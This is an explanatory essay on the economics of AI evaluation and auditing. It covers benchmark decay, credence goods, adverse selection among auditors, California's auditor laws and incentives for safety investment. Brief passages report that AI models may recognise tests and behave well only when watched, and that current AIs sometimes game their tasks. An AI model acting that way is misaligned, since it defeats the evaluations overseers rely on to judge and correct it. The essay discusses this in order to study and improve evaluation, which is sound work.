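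Keeping a test secret has drawbacks for the public. Outsiders can't check whether its questions measure what the seller claims. Evaluators who can't afford a licence have to build their own version. A weakness that one developer has fixed privately may remain in its competitors' models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that when companies keep their records of failures secret, other companies repeat the same errors.

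*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) similarly complains that businesses that use AI each pay for their own red-teaming and human review, and that none of this work adds to a common stock of tests. It calls the total cost of the duplication "enormous" but doesn't estimate it. It also says that evaluation data from one company's deployment doesn't transfer easily to another's. If so, each business would have to do much of the apparently duplicated work anyway.

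### How publication wears out a test

Secrecy is easier to defend in AI testing than in most research because publishing a test can make it less reliable. Developers gather training data from much of the web, and published test questions can end up in it by accident or by design. A model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. Any number of people can read a published test, but a developer that trains on it makes its own scores misleading for everyone who relies on them. Esposito and Zhang describe a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a good that one group can use without taking anything from another, which fits poorly with their own account of how benchmarks decay.

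Their model of the decay is useful, though. They measure the validity of a benchmark, *B*, by adding up what its questions contribute:

*B* = Σ *ω* × *φ*(*θ* − *k*) × (1 − *z*)

For each question, *ω* is its weight, *θ* is its difficulty and *k* is the ability of the best current models. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty and ability match, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't show which models are better. The last term, *z*, is 0 for a question that developers and their models have had no chance to learn, and rises to 1 when the question is completely predictable.

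If a test has 100 equally weighted questions and the best models have mastered 60 of them, those 60 contribute almost nothing to measuring these models. If 20 of the other 40 have leaked into training data, only 20 questions remain useful. Secrecy would have preserved the 20 that leaked, but models would still have mastered the 60 as they improved. Models can outgrow a test quickly. Esposito and Zhang report that models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within eighteen months of its introduction.

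In the example of the five developers, the answer can depend on how quickly the test wears out. Suppose the $18 million total benefit assumes three years of use, with equal benefits each year. If publication makes the test useless after one year, the total falls to $6 million, which barely covers the cost. Publishing the questions may therefore destroy the benefit meant to justify public funding. A method for writing new questions should last longer than any one set of them, so funders have a reason to treat the two differently.

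Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the current questions secret while publishing everything about how the test is run, including who governs it, how they choose the experts, how they check for leaks and when they retire old questions. Outsiders could then judge the test without spoiling it. The idea is sensible, but their model supports it only because they assume, without measuring either effect, that publishing questions speeds up decay and that open procedures lead to better replacements.

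### When the buyer would rather nobody learned

A developer may also fear that people will use a test's results against it. A rival could quote a bad result to customers. A regulator could open an inquiry, or someone suing the company could use the report to show that it knew about a danger before release. These expected losses reduce what the developer gains from finding the problem.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test costs $100,000 and would help a developer make repairs worth $300,000. If the developer expects disclosure to cost it $250,000, the test is worth only $50,000 to it and it won't pay the fee. It would accept the test if a grant covered the fee. But if it expects disclosure to cost it $350,000, it will refuse even a free test. Public funders would then have to pay the developer to accept the test, which would be hard to defend when a law could require it. Another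 cheap remedy would be an agreement to delay publication until the developer has made repairs.

Gains to competitors and customers may offset much of what a developer loses from a bad test result. If customers read the result and switch to a safer competitor, the competitor gains sales and the customers get a better product. A rule that kept every result confidential would make developers more willing to be tested but would remove this benefit.

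It is hard to say how much testing these fears prevent, because tests that never happened leave few records. The fears don't prevent all testing, since METR has reported publicly on vulnerabilities it found at Anthropic.

### The case made in *The Benchmark Ceiling*

Esposito and Zhang offer the most explicit economic argument that the market underproduces AI tests. They compare how much a planner, who counts the benefits to everyone, and a private producer would each invest, *I*, in the validity of a benchmark. The planner maximises the total value of that validity minus its cost, *V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*). The producer maximises *αV*(*B*) − *C*(*I*), where *α* is appropriability, the share of the value it captures, between 0 and 1. Because the producer counts only part of the benefit from each extra dollar, it invests less than the planner would.

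The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on *α* being below 1. Esposito and Zhang don't measure *α*, and they leave its value, and whether it varies between kinds of evaluation, to future research. The value of *α* greatly affects how much benefit is lost to underinvestment. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a test produces a total benefit of 12√*I* million. The best amount to spend is $36 million, which yields a net benefit of $36 million. A producer that captures half the benefit will spend only $9 million, and the net benefit falls by a quarter, to $27 million. A producer that captures 90% will spend about $29 million, and the net benefit falls by only 1%. Both producers underinvest, as the theory predicts, but a grant programme to correct the second one could easily cost more than it recovered.

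When a test is a single project that someone either builds or doesn't, an *α* below 1 may cause no market failure. In the first version of the earlier example, the five developers capture $10 million of the $18 million benefit, or 56%. They need only 33% to cover the cost, so they can buy the method. In the second version, they capture 38% but need 46%, so their share doesn't cover the cost. A funder therefore has to know how much of the benefit the buyers capture and how the cost compares with the total benefit.

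The data in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang) cover the pay of more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a recruitment platform. On average, this work pays them 15 to 25% more per hour than their main jobs. The premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

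This is reasonable evidence that experts who can do the hardest evaluation work are scarce, and it fits the claim that replacing worn-out tests will become more expensive as models improve. It doesn't help us estimate *α*, and Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their data don't establish the full social value of hard test questions. Their model also leaves out donors, who already pay for much of the work at METR and Epoch AI, so the case for public money depends on any shortfall that remains after donations.

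### Is the problem too few tests or too little sharing?

Catalini and colleagues also call for public support. They argue that evaluation suites, testing tools and knowledge about how to check AI systems benefit so many people that the market "systematically" provides too little of them. They make this claim in their advice to policymakers and do not estimate the shortfall. They add that records of rare failures resemble a natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. A large shared collection would reveal problems that several small ones would miss.

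But the same paper advises investors to buy into companies that own incident libraries, records of real outcomes and reference data for evaluations, because competitors will struggle to copy them. If that is right, companies can keep much of the benefit of this information and already have a reason to collect it. The main failure would then be Arrow's second one, in which the information exists but too few people can use it.

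The remedy depends on which of the two failures is occurring. A subsidy for collecting failure records could just make a private collection bigger. To address the sharing problem, it would be better to fund independent red-teamers, evaluators and incident researchers who publish their important findings, as Catalini and colleagues propose. They also recommend common formats for incident reports, which would cost even less and make it easier to combine what different companies know.

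### What economists have measured about research spillovers

Economists have good estimates of spillovers from corporate research, but not from AI evaluation. Spillovers are hard to estimate because another firm's research can help a company by teaching it something or hurt it by taking its customers. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found a way to separate these effects, using data on 705 listed US firms from the early 1980s to 2001. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) explains the method and extends it to 1,985 firms, with most of the data running to 2015.

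The method measures how close firms are in technology, based on whether they patent in the same fields, and how closely they compete, based on whether they sell in the same industries. Some pairs are close in one way but not the other, so the researchers can tell learning apart from competition. For each firm, they add up the research of all the other firms twice, giving more weight first to those close in technology and then to those close in markets. They then check how the firm's value, patents and productivity change with each total.

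In the original sample, a firm's market value relative to its capital was almost 4% higher when technologically similar firms did 10% more research, and about 0.8% lower when competitors did. Using the newer data, Lucking and colleagues estimated that additional research returns 58% to society and 14% to the firm that pays for it, a ratio of about four to one. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reported that the ratio had risen from three to four.

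Good times in an industry might raise every firm's research and value together, which would look like a spillover. Lucking and colleagues tested for this using changes in research tax credits, which alter what research costs a firm. The estimated effect of similar firms' research on market value shrank by about two-thirds, but the effect on productivity persisted. The evidence for spillovers therefore remains good, though their exact size is uncertain.

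The ratio of 14 to 58, about 0.24, is not a reliable estimate of the missing *α* for AI evaluation. The two figures come from listed firms with patents, most of them manufacturers, whereas many evaluators are nonprofits that give their work away. Corporate research also tends to build on earlier work, while a set of test questions can be obsolete in a year or two. And the figures count only benefits that appear in companies' sales and share prices, so they leave out attacks that were prevented because someone found a weakness in time.

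A test method without a patent is easier to copy than a patented invention, which suggests a lower *α*. But frontier developers are few enough to share the cost of a method, and a seller can keep its questions secret, which both suggest a higher *α*. The average for corporate research also combines industries with different results. For instance, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that competitors' research did more damage in pharmaceuticals than in computer hardware or medical devices.

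The broader literature gives reason to take a possible shortfall seriously. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies report on government support for computing research, considered several serious theoretical objections to public funding and still upheld the general presumption that markets spend too little on research. That presumption isn't enough to decide whether a government should pay for a particular biology test. It would also help to know how many organisations use existing free tests, what they would have paid for them, and whether developers have ever tried to buy a test together.

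## Why buyers cannot tell what they are buying

A company may be willing to pay the full cost of a good evaluation and still not get one, because it can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators*, Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence PBC helps businesses test AI, describes a client that wanted to put an AI assistant in the cars it makes but worried that it would distract drivers. No standard test covered that, so her team had to create one.

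The carmaker may not know which risks to test for. It thought of distraction, but it may not have thought about what the assistant tells a driver after a crash. The carmaker also may not know whether a test measures the risk. A tester might count how many words the assistant speaks per minute, but a talkative assistant isn't necessarily a distracting one. Finally, the carmaker may not know whether the tester did the work well, since a report can look much the same after 20 hours of testing as after 200.

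The tester knows how many hours it worked and the carmaker doesn't. Economists call this asymmetric information, and their theory of how bad sellers drive out good ones depends on it. But the tester may know no more than the carmaker about whether word counts predict distraction. Answering that question takes research. Inspecting testers won't help, because even an honest and diligent one doesn't have the answer.

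### Paying before knowing

Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper on invention describes what economists now call Arrow's information paradox. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay for it. Suppose a red-teamer finds a prompt that makes a bank's chatbot reveal customers' account details, and offers to sell it to the bank. Until the red-teamer reveals the prompt, the bank can't tell whether it is a serious discovery or a trick its engineers already know. Once the bank has seen the prompt, it can fix the flaw without paying.

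To get round this, the red-teamer can demonstrate the leak without showing the prompt, or the bank can announce in advance what it pays for each type of flaw. More often, the bank hires the red-teamer for two weeks and owns whatever they find, so it commits the money before anyone knows what that will be. Buyers of secret tests are in a similar position because a seller such as Vals AI can't show them the questions before the sale.

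The buyer's uncertainty can last well beyond the sale, as it does with any credence good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who introduced the idea in 1973, gave the example of removing an appendix. The operation helps the patient only if the appendix was diseased, and the patient has to take the surgeon's word for that.

AI evaluation is only partly a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. If a red-teamer reports an attack that works, the buyer's engineers can try it themselves. But if the red-teamer reports finding nothing, they have no attack to try and cannot easily tell whether the system is safe or the red-teamer was lazy. A year without an accident won't settle the question if no attacker made a serious attempt. Buyers can therefore check reports of flaws much more easily than reports of no flaws, which are the ones developers hope to publish before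 a release.

Evaluation services differ a lot in how easily buyers can judge their quality after purchase. A law firm that chooses a model for its score on a legal benchmark will soon find out whether the model handles contracts well. A clean result on a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons is close to a pure credence good, because the buyer would probably learn it was wrong only after someone had used the model for that purpose.

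*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a 2006 survey of the theory by Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, describes three ways an expert can exploit a customer who doesn't know what service is needed: doing too little, doing too much, and charging for work that was never done. An AI evaluator could run a standard set of questions on a model that needed weeks of expert red-teaming, sell months of testing for a chatbot that suggests recipes, or bill for a virologist who never looked at the model.

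They also show that competition can prevent this when customers have similar needs and stay with the expert who made the diagnosis. Customers must also be able to verify which service the expert provided, or the expert must be liable if the service is insufficient. Suppose a superficial audit costs the auditor 2 and a rigorous one 10, and the auditor charges 3 and 11. The profit is 1 either way, so the auditor has no reason to recommend the wrong one. But if the client can't verify which audit it got, the auditor can charge 11, do the superficial audit for 2 and keep 9.

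Both safeguards are weak in AI evaluation. Outsiders often can't see what an evaluator did, and Fathom says the question of who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm is almost entirely unresolved.

### How rigorous sellers can lose their market

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explained how the quality of goods for sale can fall when only sellers know it. Buyers of used cars can't tell which ones are defective, so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars know theirs are worth more and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale. Economists call this adverse selection.

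The same could happen with audits. The figures here are invented.

| | Rigorous audit | Superficial audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to supply | 10 | 2 |
| Worth to the buyer | 14 | 3 |
| Total gain from a sale | 4 | 1 |

If buyers could tell the two apart, they could buy rigorous audits at some price between 10 and 14. If they can't, and half of the sellers are rigorous, an audit is worth this much to them on average:

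½ × 14 + ½ × 3 = 8.5

No buyer will pay more than 8.5, and a rigorous audit costs 10, so the rigorous sellers leave. Buyers realise that only superficial audits are left and won't pay more than 3. Audits still sell at that price, but each sale produces a gain of 1 when it could have produced 4. Counting sales could therefore make the market look healthier than it is.

Rigorous sellers will stay only if buyers think that enough of them are rigorous. If *p* is the share that buyers believe to be rigorous, the condition is:

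14*p* + 3(1 − *p*) ≥ 10

This gives *p* ≥ 7/11, or about 64%. The offer depends on how many sellers buyers believe are rigorous. If every seller were rigorous but buyers thought only half were, the offer would still be 8.5 and the sellers would still leave. Even at 64% the market is fragile. The price is then 10, so a rigorous seller breaks even while a superficial one makes 8 on every audit, which will attract more superficial sellers.

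The example assumes that buyers want rigour. A developer that mainly wants a favourable report may prefer the superficial audit, but that is a conflict of interest and needs other remedies. The example also assumes that sellers depend on fees. METR takes no fees from developers, so it can't be priced out in this way.

Nobody seems to have documented adverse selection in AI evaluation. It would drive good sellers out of the market, but the clearest recent trend is that new sellers are arriving. There is much better evidence that buyers can't judge quality, which is the condition that makes adverse selection possible.

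### What evaluators and their customers report

For an earlier article, *The Missing Layer*, Fathom spoke to businesses that deploy AI. Fathom says these businesses need independent assurance that they can point to, but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. This is Fathom's own summary of those conversations, and NPR notes that the nonprofit has pushed for legislation on independent verification.

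For its follow-up, Fathom interviewed people who sell assurance. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." Established sellers have an interest in saying this, because accreditation could keep newer competitors out. But the interviewees also made admissions that don't help their sales. Chowdhury said she has to help the client define good performance in every engagement. Brown said AI agents can meet so many situations that an outside auditor may have to test small components separately and then judge that the whole is "probably safe to use".

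Buyers may not know which service they are asking for. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that "AI audit" can mean a review of a company's governance or a test for unfair bias, which are quite different jobs. Two auditors could therefore honestly quote very different prices for an "AI audit".

Researchers who spoke to NPR doubted how much the tests themselves show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluation researcher, said results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that the company is losing the ability to evaluate how they behave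 when they think nobody is watching. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, and a more diligent evaluator won't necessarily notice.

Evaluations still have value. Mallen also said there is fairly strong evidence that when current AIs game their tasks, they aren't pursuing a goal far beyond the task. That is useful to know even if it might not hold for the next generation of models.

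Evaluators also work under different conditions at different developers, which makes their reports hard to compare. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. AVERI, which campaigns for audits, led that paper, and several of its co-authors work for evaluators, but SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra fit the paper's account. If one model gets four days of testing and another gets four weeks, the first may have the cleaner report because its evaluators had less time.

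The most systematic evidence comes from *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study by university researchers and members of an AI safety research programme. It scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how much each disclosed, using a scale from 0 to 2. The scores do not measure the quality of the evaluations, so a report could earn full marks by explaining that nobody had reviewed it.

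| What the report should disclose | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Developers wrote many of these reports about their own models, but outside evaluators did no better on the last item, where all seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes scored zero. Scores also varied within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across all items. Practice has probably improved since then, because several evaluators have adopted the AEF-1 standard, which includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest.

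### Signals that could help a buyer

Buyers can't observe quality directly, so they usually rely on reputation as a proxy. According to Fathom, a Fortune 100 company that needs an AI evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised names. An evaluator that expects years of business has a reason not to ruin its reputation for a quick profit. But this incentive depends on customers eventually discovering bad work, and after a clean report they may never do so. Relying on reputation also makes it hard for a good newcomer to win a first client.

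A standard defines the service so buyers can compare offers. For decades, financial auditors have checked companies' books against shared accounting rules, and laboratories can certify a toaster because it works the same way every day. An AI system may change with the next update, which makes a fixed test less useful. Chowdhury would prefer a standard that specifies what an evaluation should accomplish and lets the evaluator choose the test.

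A standard shows only what a seller has promised. With accreditation, an outside body checks whether the seller can deliver it, and Brown told Fathom that he would build this piece of infrastructure first. Accreditation works as a signal if superficial sellers can't pass, or would have to spend so much to pass that they may as well do rigorous work. An accreditor could plant flaws in a model and count how many each candidate finds. Medical laboratories already take a similar exam, analysing samples whose contents the examiner knows. Planting flaws would measure skill quite directly, though only at finding the types of flaw the accreditor thought of.

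Disclosure can help even without an accreditor. Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card, a structured account of an evaluation that covers the five items in the table and any independent review. For each item, evaluators would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The carmaker could then see that its tester spent four days when a rival would have spent twenty. This gives buyers some of the verifiability that Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory requires, but it verifies effort better than skill. Someone would also have to check a few cards, because a dishonest evaluator can lie on the form.

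Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an audit's conclusions rest on the company's word. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, which matches the best current practice and which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI. At Level 2, which they suggest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks from the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Level 4 would require continuous verification strong enough for the auditor to rule out any significant deception by the company.

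In the invented example, labels like these would let buyers offer 14 for a rigorous audit and 3 for a superficial one. The labels would stop working once superficial auditors could claim the higher level without penalty, so Brundage and colleagues call for credible oversight of auditors.

An insurer's requirements could be a more credible signal, because an insurer that covers the carmaker against accidents caused by the assistant stands to lose money if it accepts a bad audit. It also has many clients, so over time it can see whose audits precede the most claims. This should work best for frequent, modest losses, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong refunds. It will work badly for catastrophes that haven't happened yet, because insurers have no past claims to learn from.

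### California's two laws

California has begun to create some of this through legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires companies to buy an audit.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it sets up | Official designation of "independent verification organisations" | A public register of AI auditors |
| When | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Register due by 1 January 2029 |
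| Must an auditor take part? | No | Yes, to sell or conduct audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
| What the state looks at | Expertise, methods, staff and independence | Information the auditor supplies, and later any reports of misconduct |

SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor that wants the designation must submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for judging applicants and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, for example after misrepresentations, poor record-keeping or cybersecurity lapses. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and on funding changes that bear on their independence. An earlier version, which the California Assembly analysed, would have created a special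 commission to publish minimum and more advanced standards. The final law gives the job to an existing agency, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

AB 1405 is compulsory but screens auditors less strictly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by submitting its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that explains the basis for any accuracy claims. A superficial auditor could supply all of that. The law still requires auditors to assign competent people, keep records for ten years and avoid auditing their own work, and the agency can remove auditors that break the rules. How much buyers can learn from a registration number will therefore depend on how often the agency investigates.

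The law also requires something like an audit card. The auditor's report must state the scope, results and limitations of the audit, including any material gaps in access. But the auditor gives this report to the audited company, so an insurer or customer will see it only if the company shares it. The definition of a covered audit is also narrow. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably falls outside it, unless some other state law requires controls that depend on the test.

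The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an earlier draft of the bill. At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" and argued that without objective standards, a register would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits. The Chamber has an interest in fewer rules, but buyers might well take a state registration number as a sign of quality. The law partly addresses this by requiring a prominent notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

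Newsom has since ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster and convened four experts to suggest further changes. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and the state's emergency services office on a report that Newsom presented in Washington on 18 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), one of the report's aims is to make sure that auditors produce accurate risk assessments and not just "regulatory theater".

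The report recommends that the state set baseline standards itself (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026) and make independent testing mandatory. Designation would also become a licence, which the state could revoke from auditors that lack independence or expertise (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

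A revocable licence is a stronger signal than an entry in a register because a superficial auditor would find it harder to get and would have more to lose. The legislature would still have to pass the proposals, and the state would have to define a sufficient test. Brown told Fathom that no hard standards for that exist.

### What public money could fix

If the government subsidised every audit because buyers can't judge evaluations, it would attract more superficial sellers and have to spend more and more to keep a worsening market going. In the invented example, a subsidy of 1.5 per audit would bring a rigorous seller's income up to 10, just enough to stay. But half of the money would go to superficial sellers, who would make 8 on each audit, so more of them would enter the market. If the share of rigorous sellers fell to 40%, buyers would offer only 7.4, and the subsidy would have to rise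 to 2.6.

A check that reliably identified rigorous auditors would work better. It would raise the gain from each sale from 1 to 4, so it would be worth having at any cost below 3 per audit. If it cost 1, a rigorous audit would cost 11 in total and still be worth 14 to the buyer. Buyers and auditors could pay for the check themselves, so buyers' uncertainty alone doesn't justify taxpayer funding, even for inspecting auditors.

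The case for paying the initial costs is stronger. Someone has to write the standard and build the models with planted flaws before anyone can sit the exam, and every buyer benefits whether or not it contributed. Relying on fees can also backfire while the industry is small, because few auditors share the cost. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered all of that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large consultancy could easily afford this, but a small specialist might leave the market even if its work was rigorous.

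The case for public funding is strongest for measurement science. If nobody knows whether a test predicts what a model will do outside the laboratory, hiring more evaluators will produce more results of unknown value, and accrediting them will certify only that they ran the test correctly. A study that answered this question would help every evaluator and buyer, so no single one has enough reason to pay for it.

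Research and evaluation overlap, because evaluators learn what works by testing real models. A grant could pay several evaluators to test the same model separately and publish how far their results differ. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, similarly argues that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work.

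Spending on standards may lock in poor tests if the standards are written before the science is ready. Once a standard names a test, evaluators train their staff to run it, developers prepare their models for it, and buyers stop paying for anything else. A better test then has to displace one that everybody already uses. SB 813 could add to the problem because it makes an audit performed to an identified standard relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, which gives companies a reason to prefer a listed standard to a better unlisted one. The agency's working groups must also include engineers from AI companies, who understand the systems well but whose employers would benefit from easy tests.

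The California laws offer some protection against this. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available." But regular review may be too slow for AI. A standard requiring the SuperGLUE language tests, for example, could have become obsolete before its first revision.

The objection applies strongly to standards that prescribe particular tests, but much less to rules on disclosure and conduct. Whatever test an evaluator runs, the buyer will want to know how long it took, what the evaluator couldn't see and who paid. Governments can require this disclosure now and leave the choice of tests open until there is better evidence about which ones work.

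## Harm to outsiders and the demand that laws create

Even a developer that could judge evaluators perfectly would buy too little evaluation if other people bore most of the harm that evaluation prevents. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. Patients may die, and the hospital will lose income. The developer may lose some customers and perhaps a lawsuit. The patients' losses are an externality because they never bought anything from the developer and so had no chance to pay it for a safer model.

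### What a developer will pay for

A developer that cares only about profit will buy an evaluation if:

*r* × *H* × *f* + *g* > *c*

Here *r* is the reduction in the probability of the harm, *H* is the harm in money, *f* is the fraction of it that the developer would bear, *g* is any commercial gain, and *c* is the cost of the evaluation. For society as a whole, the evaluation is worth buying whenever *r* × *H* exceeds *c*, no matter who bears the harm.

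A hypothetical evaluation costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion harm by one percentage point. It avoids an expected $50 million of harm, ten times its cost. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the harm, it saves an expected $2.5 million, so it doesn't buy the evaluation. If a good result would also bring in $3 million of business from customers who trust the company more, the developer's expected benefit rises to $5.5 million and it buys the evaluation. Without that business, it would have to bear more than 10% of the harm for its savings to exceed the cost.

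The fraction can be small because victims may never learn which model the criminal used, a court may blame the criminal and not the developer, or the harm may exceed the value of everything the company owns.

An evaluation reduces harm only if the developer acts on it, and acting on it can cost much more than the test. Suppose repairs and delayed sales cost another $20 million on average. Testing and repairing the model is still worth $25 million to society, but the developer would do both only if it bore more than half of the harm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, has warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A law that makes developers buy tests may therefore achieve little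 if they can ignore the results.

### The optimistic case

If the commercial gain *g* is large enough, the size of *f* doesn't matter. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors can give companies strong reasons to make AI safer. They start from the observation that businesses hold back from using AI because they can't tell how risky it is, and they value an AI project as follows:

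Risk-adjusted value = expected return − *λ* × *σ*

The standard deviation *σ* measures how widely the returns might vary, and *λ* measures how much the business dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects an AI assistant to earn it $10 million, with a standard deviation of $8 million, and its *λ* is 0.5. The project is worth $6 million to the bank. If an evaluation and the repairs that follow it halve the standard deviation, the project is worth $8 million, so the bank would pay up to $2 million for the evaluation and repairs. It might pay the evaluator directly or pay more for a model that somebody has already tested.

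Customers do appear to push risk back onto their suppliers. Tomei and colleagues report that, to keep up their sales, some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. Such a promise gives a provider good reason to look for faults. Tomei and colleagues also report that owners of commercial property put on new roofs and made other improvements after insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. An AI insurer could similarly charge a company less if it commissions a good evaluation.

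Publicity might do the same job without an insurer. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers with good results have a reason to reveal them, which exposes the sellers who stay silent. Suppose four developers have models that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test. If nobody publishes, customers assume each model scores the average, 60. The developer with 90 publishes to stand out. Customers now expect an average of 50 from the other three, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That lowers the expected average to 40, so the developer with 50 publishes. Customers can then work out that the last developer has the worst model, even though no law requires disclosure.

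### Where customers, insurers and investors fall short

The disclosure argument assumes that testing and publishing cost nothing. Suppose they cost each developer the equivalent of 15 points on the score. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish. The developer with 50 would gain only 10 points over the 40 that customers expect of a silent developer, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it apart from the developer with 30. Silence is also harder to interpret when customers don't know whether a developer has taken the test, since an untested model may be good or bad.

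Imprecise tests weaken the argument further. If a safe model often scores poorly by chance, its developer has less reason to risk a test, and customers have less reason to believe a good score. The argument also requires customers to notice when a result is missing. Staufer and colleagues found that developers already leave a good deal out of their published evaluations. Developers would find this hard to sustain if customers punished every omission.

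Even a precise, free test with attentive readers won't create enough demand if those readers aren't the people in danger. A company choosing a model to write software benefits from good software but gains almost nothing from a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to make a pathogen. Tomei and colleagues' formula has the same limit. They note that its expected return is private and doesn't automatically include harm to others, and they don't claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

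Insurers and investors mostly pass on incentives that come from somewhere else. In the example, if a developer liable for 5% of the harm buys the evaluation, its insurer's expected payout falls by $2.5 million. The insurer can't profitably offer a larger discount than that, so the developer still won't spend $5 million. An investor makes much the same calculation, because the company's value falls by what it would owe and the sales it would lose, not by what the hospital's patients would suffer. Better information would help insurers and investors price the developer's risk, but that risk will include the harm to outsiders only if someone makes the developer bear it.

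### A model of the AI supply chain

A developer may also spend too little on safety when all the harm falls on its own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider bears none of this harm directly, but agencies will pay more for a safer model.

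In the model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then decide how much to spend on making their own versions safer, and finally compete for travellers. Each agency's cost per unit of output is:

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

The first term, *a*, is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the extra cost of accidents, which shrinks as the agency's safety investment *k* and the provider's investment *n* increase. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general safety work carries over to the agency's particular task, and *β* reflects how quickly additional training reduces accidents.

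Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. The provider may invest too little, since its work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. For instance, it invests only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry when *ρ* is one half, the agencies also invest, they pay fixed subscription fees, and bargaining gives the provider half of the gains. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately and so don't reach that deal.

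In Tsoy's model, mandatory minimum safety levels never reduce total safety investment. Moderate requirements can also raise the industry's profits, while very strict ones may drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents increase investment but lower profits. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but the government pays for them, though it might recover some of the money by taxing the industry.

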